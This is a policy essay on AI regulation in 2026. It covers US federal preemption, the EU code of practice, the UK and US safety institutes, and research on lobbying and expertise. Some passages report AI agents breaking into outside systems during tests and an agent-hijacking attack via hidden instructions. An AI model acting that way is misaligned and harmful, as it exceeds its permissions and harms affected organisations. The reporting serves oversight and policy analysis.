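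In June, Trahan's office had promised "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). On 19 November, after Democrats won control of the next Congress, she published an outline that replaced the clause with floor preemption, under which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state could not keep a 30-day one. The full text had not appeared by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the rewrite would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build successor systems with little human involvement.

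Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A Democratic House could pass her version, but the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, and Trump could veto it. In its March 2026 framework, his administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting California and New York go further. The changes make the bill better for people who want strict rules, but probably less likely to become law while Trump is president.

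A floor also leaves a practical problem, because someone has to decide which law is stricter. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but exempt more companies. A court could compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole, and the answers might differ. If the statute doesn't settle this, companies will ask judges to decide.

Unless both houses pass the July bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia had no confidence that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one either, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Another panelist, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia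 plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose that bill's main duties.

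## Can outside experts write binding rules? The European code of practice

While Congress argued over the FRONTIER Act, the European Union already had a binding law on many of the same risks, the AI Act of 2024. The Act covers the developers of the most capable models, but legislators left most of the detail to a code of practice written by thirteen independent experts. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepts it as a way of showing that they obey the Act. The experts could therefore write much of the set of working rules, whereas the sponsors of SB 1047 needed a legislature and a governor to approve every line.

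### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI. It would have set strict rules for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. This approach did not fit general-purpose models well, because one model can do both jobs and thousands of others. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and other groups pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of national ministers, suggested treating such models separately, and France developed the idea in 2022. The European Parliament proposed tiered duties in June 2023.

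Uuk has a motive to stress his employer's foresight, but the order of events supports his main point that outsiders identified the problem before ChatGPT made it politically urgent. It is unknown whether their comments prompted Slovenia's suggestion.

The duties almost disappeared at the last stage of negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral had lobbied against binding duties. In December the negotiators settled on binding but broadly worded duties, with a code to supply the details. A code is also easier to revise than a statute, which partly answers Holden Karnofsky's worry that governments get stuck with rules that no longer make sense.

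### What the Act requires and what a signature brings

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the risks the models pose in the EU; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the models against theft and attack.

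The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The cluster of 30,000 chips that would need 96 days to reach California's threshold would reach Europe's in less than ten days. DeepSeek's V3 would fall below the European threshold, although the Commission can also place a model in the class because of its abilities.

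Article 55 does not define an adequate evaluation or how much risk is too much. A company that signs the code can rely on it to show compliance. The European Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The code does not bind anyone by itself, but a company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must satisfy the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of meeting them.

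### The drafting

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Those who worked on safety included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They were in a much stronger position than people who only send in comments, but the Commission chose them, so this channel was open to fewer people than the public consultation.

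More than 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics and campaign groups, took part in that consultation. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. According to the European Commission, they received 354 written submissions on the first draft and had about three weeks between the comment deadline and the second draft.

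Three provisions of the safety and security chapter changed a good deal between the first draft and the last:

| Provision | November 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Six types, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four types: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation. Others optional | The same four, plus a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
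| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, such as the AI Office or third parties | Required unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searched and found no qualified evaluator |
| Publication | Safety frameworks and reports, with redactions | Information needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Summaries of frameworks and reports, where needed for the same purpose |

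The list of risks suits people who worry about catastrophes, whose main concerns appeared in every draft. Civil rights groups did worse, because the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) let companies choose whether to assess discrimination as a risk. The month it came out, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was narrowing a law they had already agreed. The final text partly reversed the change by including a general duty to look for further risks. Safety specialists also lost ground, because the final text no longer lists automated AI research as a separate risk. That omission now looks like a mistake, since in October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers about escaped models and AI systems that improve themselves.

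The specialists secured a general requirement for outside evaluation, but the companies secured exceptions to it. The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one could apply widely if such evaluators remain scarce, although a developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The companies gained the most on publication, because they may keep their full reports from the public, though they must still give them to the AI Office. National governments had less visible influence on these clauses. Their larger victory came in 2023, when they helped to keep the duties in the statute vague.

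These attributions are inferences from the texts. The drafts record what changed, and seldom at whose request.

The experts also turned some of the Act's loose phrases into numbers. Under the code, "without undue delay" means two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious breach of a model's cybersecurity, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives companies some room to decide that nothing reportable has happened.

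The best evidence of the experts' influence is a remark by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 does not mention outside experts; that duty comes from the code. The official who enforces the Act now describes it as part of the law. The EU's Court of Justice could disagree, since only it can interpret the Act authoritatively, but a company that wants to avoid outside testing would have to be prepared to challenge her reading in court.

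### Did companies have privileged access?

Most participants joined large online meetings, but the developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called this privileged access. They complained that campaigners had mostly been limited to typing questions and voting for one another's, and that the code was weaker as a result.

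The Commission answered that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. When it published the second draft, it had also said it would share workshop minutes with all participants. The Act gives some basis for treating developers differently, because it lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up a code and gives campaigners and academics a supporting role.

The minutes are a fair answer to the charge of secrecy. But someone who reads a summary of what Google told the chairs can't question the chairs about it, and "the same channels" is a strange description of a process with separate workshops for one group. The chairs needed to talk to developers, who know better than anyone what their tests can detect, but they could have held equally small meetings with independent evaluators and civil rights groups. It is harder to say how much the workshops changed the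 code. It became more lenient toward companies on publication and outside testing, as the critics say, but the companies could have won those changes through written comments.

### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other large Chinese developer. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta was the most prominent company to refuse. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

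Kaplan had a point, because the rule on outside evaluation goes beyond the words of Article 55, though it is defensible as a reasonable reading of the duty to use state-of-the-art methods. But Meta gained little by refusing to sign, because the Act still applies to it. Signing was also a modest burden for the leading developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already published safety frameworks of the kind the code requires.

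### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to correct a fault. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum is $150 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

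The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

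The safety questions became more pressing that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *AI must remain under human direction*.

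On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the companies had been filing incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a duty to report incidents will miss the worst ones unless developers must also monitor their systems well enough to notice them.

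Virkkunen said a formal investigation was a possible next step, but the Commission had announced no fine or restriction by the end of November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several safety groups urged EU leaders that month to use the full range of powers, up to removal from the market. The groups also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Three months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, so the lack of penalties is only weak evidence so far of whether the Commission is willing to impose them.

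### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, also see a gap. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, replies that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions.

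Article 55 supports the Commission a little, since it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if a company that sells a model must answer for how it developed it, while a model that never goes on sale is exempt. On that reading, the exemption would not protect tests of a model already on the market. But it would protect a developer that shelved an unreleased model after it broke into a hospital's computers, which is unlikely to be what legislators wanted. No court has ruled on the question.

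Limited staff and access to models also constrain enforcement. The AI Office employs about 125 people. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that it had 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI* that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models. The Commission has been able to demand access since August, and it is also building secure facilities to test models itself.

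### Reach beyond Europe

The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, even if the company trained it elsewhere. Developers usually sell the same model worldwide, so an evaluation done for EU regulators also tests the model that people use in the United States or Japan. This gives European rules, and the experts who drafted them, some influence over products in countries that never adopted those rules.

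The Commission's power to stop a release is narrower, because it covers only the European market. A developer that dislikes an order can keep selling its model elsewhere and make Europeans wait. The American government can also interfere, since a European right to inspect a model is much less useful if American law forbids the company to hand it over. It took months for the EU to test Mythos after the American export control orders, and an EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that this could happen again.

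President Trump has threatened the EU over its treatment of American technology companies. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he said the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). So far the duties on general-purpose models have survived this pressure, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). As in Colorado, legislators delayed rules that had not yet started to apply.

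### Has any company changed a model?

No developer is publicly known to have altered, delayed or withdrawn a model because of the code or the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The closest candidate is Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the code suggests this kind of staged release. But Anthropic's stated reason was that criminals might use the model for hacking, a concern it would have had without any European law. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024 and blamed European regulation, but its dispute was mainly about data protection.

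The rules have had more effect on what companies disclose. Commission officials say developers have given them information they would not otherwise have had, though the officials will not describe it. Outsiders may also not see some changes to testing, since a developer that ran an extra evaluation to satisfy the code would have no particular reason to announce it. The full reports that would show such changes go to the AI Office, and the final draft of the code let companies keep them from everyone else.

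## What do technical experts achieve inside agencies?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many of the most capable models before their release, though it has never had the European Commission's new power to demand access to a frontier model. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also works by voluntary agreement. Both hire people who could earn more at an AI developer, so they are a good test of what specialists can achieve inside government.

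### Two institutes without legal powers

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a research organisation within the science department, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It can't fine a company, license a model or order anyone to hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

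At the same time, the US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. The British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although nearly all the leading developers are American.

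Access to models depends on agreements with the companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release, and AISI has similar arrangements. The companies get free testing by people with security clearances, who know things about weapons and hostile states that a private tester may not. The published descriptions of the agreements don't include a duty to delay a release until testing is finished.

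### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

The developer first gives the testers access to the model, ideally including a version without safeguards, because testers can't measure a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them. The testers then measure dangerous abilities. They may ask the model questions that expert biologists find difficult, or give it tools and a computer network and tell it to break in. They compare the model's scores with those of earlier models and human experts. Separately, they attack the finished safeguards to see whether a determined user could get past them.

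The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in December 2024. The American team gave it 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. A score like this depends partly on how hard the testers try. If a model solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

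1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Better tools and instructions can also raise the success rate per attempt. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low one may only show that the testers ran out of time. An attacker with months may do better than a government team with a week or two.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can make a serious mistake while booking the right flight, so testers have to examine every step. According to the story, which ABC News carried, there is still no standard way to do this.

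### A flaw in ChatGPT Agent

The clearest documented case of a government test changing a product dates from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to the agent and continued to attack it after release. Its researchers found two security flaws that they and OpenAI at first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. The researchers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

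OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. In the same period, AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its classifiers and its product in response. Anthropic described a similar experience with the two institutes, including a bypass that made it redesign part of its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

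These accounts come mostly from the companies and the institutes, and both have reasons to present the work as a success. But the ChatGPT Agent case is specific enough to be convincing, and OpenAI had to admit to a serious flaw to describe it. The case also shows why voluntary testing works best on problems like this one. No company wants strangers to take over its customers' accounts, and the repair took OpenAI a day's work. If CAISI had found the model too dangerous to sell, OpenAI would have had a much stronger motive to disagree. Neither institute is publicly known to have made a developer cancel a release.

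Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, wait for the results, repair a fault or publish what the testers found. Their findings can have legal consequences only when another part of government acts on them, as the Commerce Department may have done with CAISI's tests of Fable 5 before lifting its export order.

### Seventeen days without first access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them, which showed that the companies' goodwill was not enough to guarantee AISI access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold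 models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying only certain American organisations could use it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House reversed its position after 17 days.

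If a model can find unknown flaws in government computers, American officials have grounds to ask that nobody else, even an ally, see it until those flaws are repaired. But the request meant that AISI needed permission from a foreign government as well as from the companies. A British statute could not have fully solved this, because an American company would still have had to obey an American order, but it would have allowed Britain to keep an untested model off its own market.

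AISI also has influence that doesn't depend on early access. It publishes Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers use, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to build on this by helping to set the requirements that an existing accreditation body could use to certify British testing firms. This work would need a wider mandate from ministers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that it could overstretch the technical staff.

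### A letter to the prime minister

Specialists inside government can also brief the people in charge, and AISI has done this with some success. In November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. They added that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

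Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He said he wanted the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on principles for keeping AI under human control. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will lead. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

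The letter probably had a limited effect. Burnham had already promoted AISI at the United Nations in September, so the directors were writing to someone who agreed with much of what they said. They probably gave him expert support for his position and some precise language, which is more than most outside experts achieve. He offered the companies AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but he did not announce a law requiring either.

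### How specialists get in

The most direct route into an agency is to apply for a job. AISI has attracted leading researchers even though it pays less than the private sector. Jade Leung helped found the research group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked on governance at OpenAI and then became AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In the United States, the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

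US federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. These secondments can last up to two years, with a possible extension to four, and the lending organisation can keep paying the person's salary. An agency can therefore get a specialist it could not afford or could not hire quickly.

Fellowships are meant for people with technical knowledge but no experience of government. TechCongress, founded by the former congressional aide Travis Moore, has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Its fellows interview with several offices, and TechCongress pays them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Both programmes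 rely on foundation money, and Horizon's main early funder was Open Philanthropy.

A congressional office may have only one or two people covering all of science and technology, so a single fellow can make a visible difference. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through the TechCongress fellowship in 2017 and stayed on as an adviser. In 2018 Wyden urged the Pentagon to encrypt connections to its public websites, and it agreed. Few politicians would have thought of this technical reform. But Soghoian was already well known, and Wyden might have hired him without the fellowship.

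### What the evaluations measured

Published assessments of these programmes come mostly from the programmes themselves. They count placements, ask fellows and host offices whether they were satisfied, and record how many fellows stay in public service. These are reasonable things to measure, but they do not show how much the programme changed. Suppose that 70 of 100 fellows are still working in policy three years later. If 50 of them would have found such work anyway, the programme added 20 people, not 70. (The numbers are invented.)

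A fellowship programme with more good applicants than places could choose among its finalists by lottery, then follow the careers of those who lost to estimate what its fellows would have done without it. No AI policy fellowship is known to have published such a comparison, and it would measure only the effect on careers. It is much harder to find out whether a fellow changed a bill, because legislative staff seldom record who suggested each clause.

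### The dispute over funding

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows, who were working in congressional offices, the Pentagon and other agencies while Congress considered AI laws. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Critics said this network of funders and fellows was drawing attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that the rules it favoured, such as licences for the most capable models, would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

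Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to advocate, that its funders did not choose or place them, and that the host offices made their own decisions. Open Philanthropy also denied acting for the companies. Their answer is convincing on direct control, since nobody produced an instruction from a funder to a fellow. But even without giving instructions, a funder that pays for specialists in AI and biosecurity makes it easier for an office to work on those subjects than on, say, labour law. Because the staff are free, the office also has little reason to consider which specialists it would have paid for itself.

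In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund a group of AI fellows in Congress, placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress would therefore probably rely more on the industry if it ended foundation-funded fellowships and did not pay for its own experts. The better remedy is for Congress to pay the fellows itself and publish who paid for them before.

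That same month Politico reported that RAND, a research institute, had helped to draft parts of President Biden's AI order after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had left his White House post in 2022. RAND confirmed that its staff had advised the government on the order and described this as ordinary technical help. Few groups of outside specialists have influenced a major government decision on AI so directly, though the order was in force for less than 15 months.

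### Positions that a president can take away

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs, NIST to write guidelines for testing dangerous models, and agencies to hire AI specialists quickly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the developers' reports routine, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting requirement lapsed. CAISI continued because the department could run it under NIST's general powers, but its director left within weeks.

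CAISI's leadership has been unstable ever since. In April 2026 the administration hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

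The White House has also taken more control over the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

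Some people think this could bring CAISI more money and more attention from officials, which is possible because advice is more useful close to the person who decides. But testers who report to political staff may find it harder to publish unwelcome results, and CAISI had already stopped publishing. Outsiders can't tell whether it still finds faults in models or whether the companies fix them.

CAISI takes part in the voluntary testing scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026, which asks developers for up to 30 days of access before release. Even a developer that cooperates fully may not have to change anything unless it agrees that something is wrong.

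No court could enforce the White House Accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, though it met all six signatories on 3 December and announced some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details:

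| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including ways to keep models from entering computer systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the Accord |

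These promises are more useful than the Accord's original single page, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. Each company will also write its own standards, so it could choose ones that its models already satisfy and still meet every deadline. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testers have left if the largest companies set up or hire their own evaluators.

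Stricter rules may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump formed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of them is an AI researcher. The announcement set no deadline, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, but MeriTalk (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, which makes them due by 1 February 2027.

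Clayton said in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that the group was considering mandatory incident reporting. He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. If the group recommends mandatory reporting, specialists at CAISI could start receiving information that companies would prefer to keep to themselves. But the recommendation would not be binding, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

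### The Office of Technology Assessment

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June to put CAISI into law. A statute would not guarantee CAISI's survival, because Congress has already created a body of technical experts by statute and then closed it.

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 established the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise Congress on science and technology. Twelve members of Congress governed it, with equal numbers from each house and each party. By the 1990s it had about 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million, which would be more than $40 million today. The OTA produced roughly 750 studies. Its staff consulted outside experts and interest groups, and usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

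Some reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had measurable effects. In 1979 OTA calculated that vaccinating people over 65 against pneumococcal pneumonia would cost about $1,000 for each year of healthy life gained, far less than many treatments the government already paid for. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, did not then cover preventive vaccines, but Congress changed the law in 1980 to cover this one. A 1983 OTA study found little scientific evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. The vaccine is the better example of OTA's influence because its analysts supplied a cost estimate that the debate had lacked, whereas others had also criticised lie detectors.

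OTA also made enemies in 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Carter thought a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. Supporters of the plan attacked the paper, and some Republicans still held it against OTA a decade later.

In 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. They argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was slow, since a major study could take two years, and that other bodies could do the same work. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not agree, and OTA closed in September 1995.

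Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had survived for two decades by being useful to both parties and favouring neither. This made its work credible, but it also meant that few members thought they had much to lose when it closed. OTA was small enough to cut easily and was part of Congress, so closing it let the new majority show voters that it was cutting Congress's own budget first.

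CAISI would face the same danger even if the June bill became law, because a statute can authorise funding without providing it. AISI has no statute but is now better protected in practice, because the prime minister uses its work and has increased its budget. That protection depends on his remaining interested and in office.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created OTA, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it in a spending bill. The House approved $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final law did not include the money.

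## What do studies of lobbying and evidence show about who is heard?

People retell the stories of the OTA's vaccine study and the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent because such cases of expert influence are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what an expert can normally expect. Political scientists and economists have looked for better evidence by sampling ordinary cases and running experiments on officials. Few of their studies concern AI, but AI bills go through the same committees as other bills, and American agencies would write AI rules by the same procedure as other rules.

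### Why influence is hard to measure

The obvious way to measure a group's influence is to count how often it gets what it asks for. Suppose one group supports only bills that have an 80 per cent chance of passing anyway. It wins four times in five and changes nothing. Another group takes on bills that have a 10 per cent chance and doubles it. That group loses four times in five but achieves much more. (The figures are invented.)

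*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) explains that campaign money raises the same difficulty. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if no politician cared about the money. If donors concentrate on undecided politicians instead, their money may appear to have no effect even when it does. A politician may also help someone in the hope of a future donation that no record will show.

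Successful opposition is even harder to see. A company that persuades a committee chairman not to hold a hearing leaves no vote, no amendment and often no document. The White House letter that stopped Utah's HB 286 became public, but a legislator who expects such a letter may never introduce a bill. This also distorts the history of influence. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that historians often credit significant policy changes to advocacy groups, although business groups are much more numerous. Because those historians were studying changes, their work would hardly mention a trade association that spent the same years preventing them.

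### Money and the status quo

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, chose issues at random instead of picking famous ones. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the greatest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about these issues. They grouped participants who wanted the same outcome on an issue into "sides", 214 in all, and followed every issue for about four years.

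Policy stayed the same on almost seven issues in ten after two years and on about six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. A bill has to get through many stages, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of them. They can also win because Congress is busy with other issues.

Money predicted the winner badly. For individual organisations, the correlation between any measure of resources and success never reached 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Baumgartner and colleagues then compared the opposing sides on each issue:

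| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying expenditure | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 31 | 45% |

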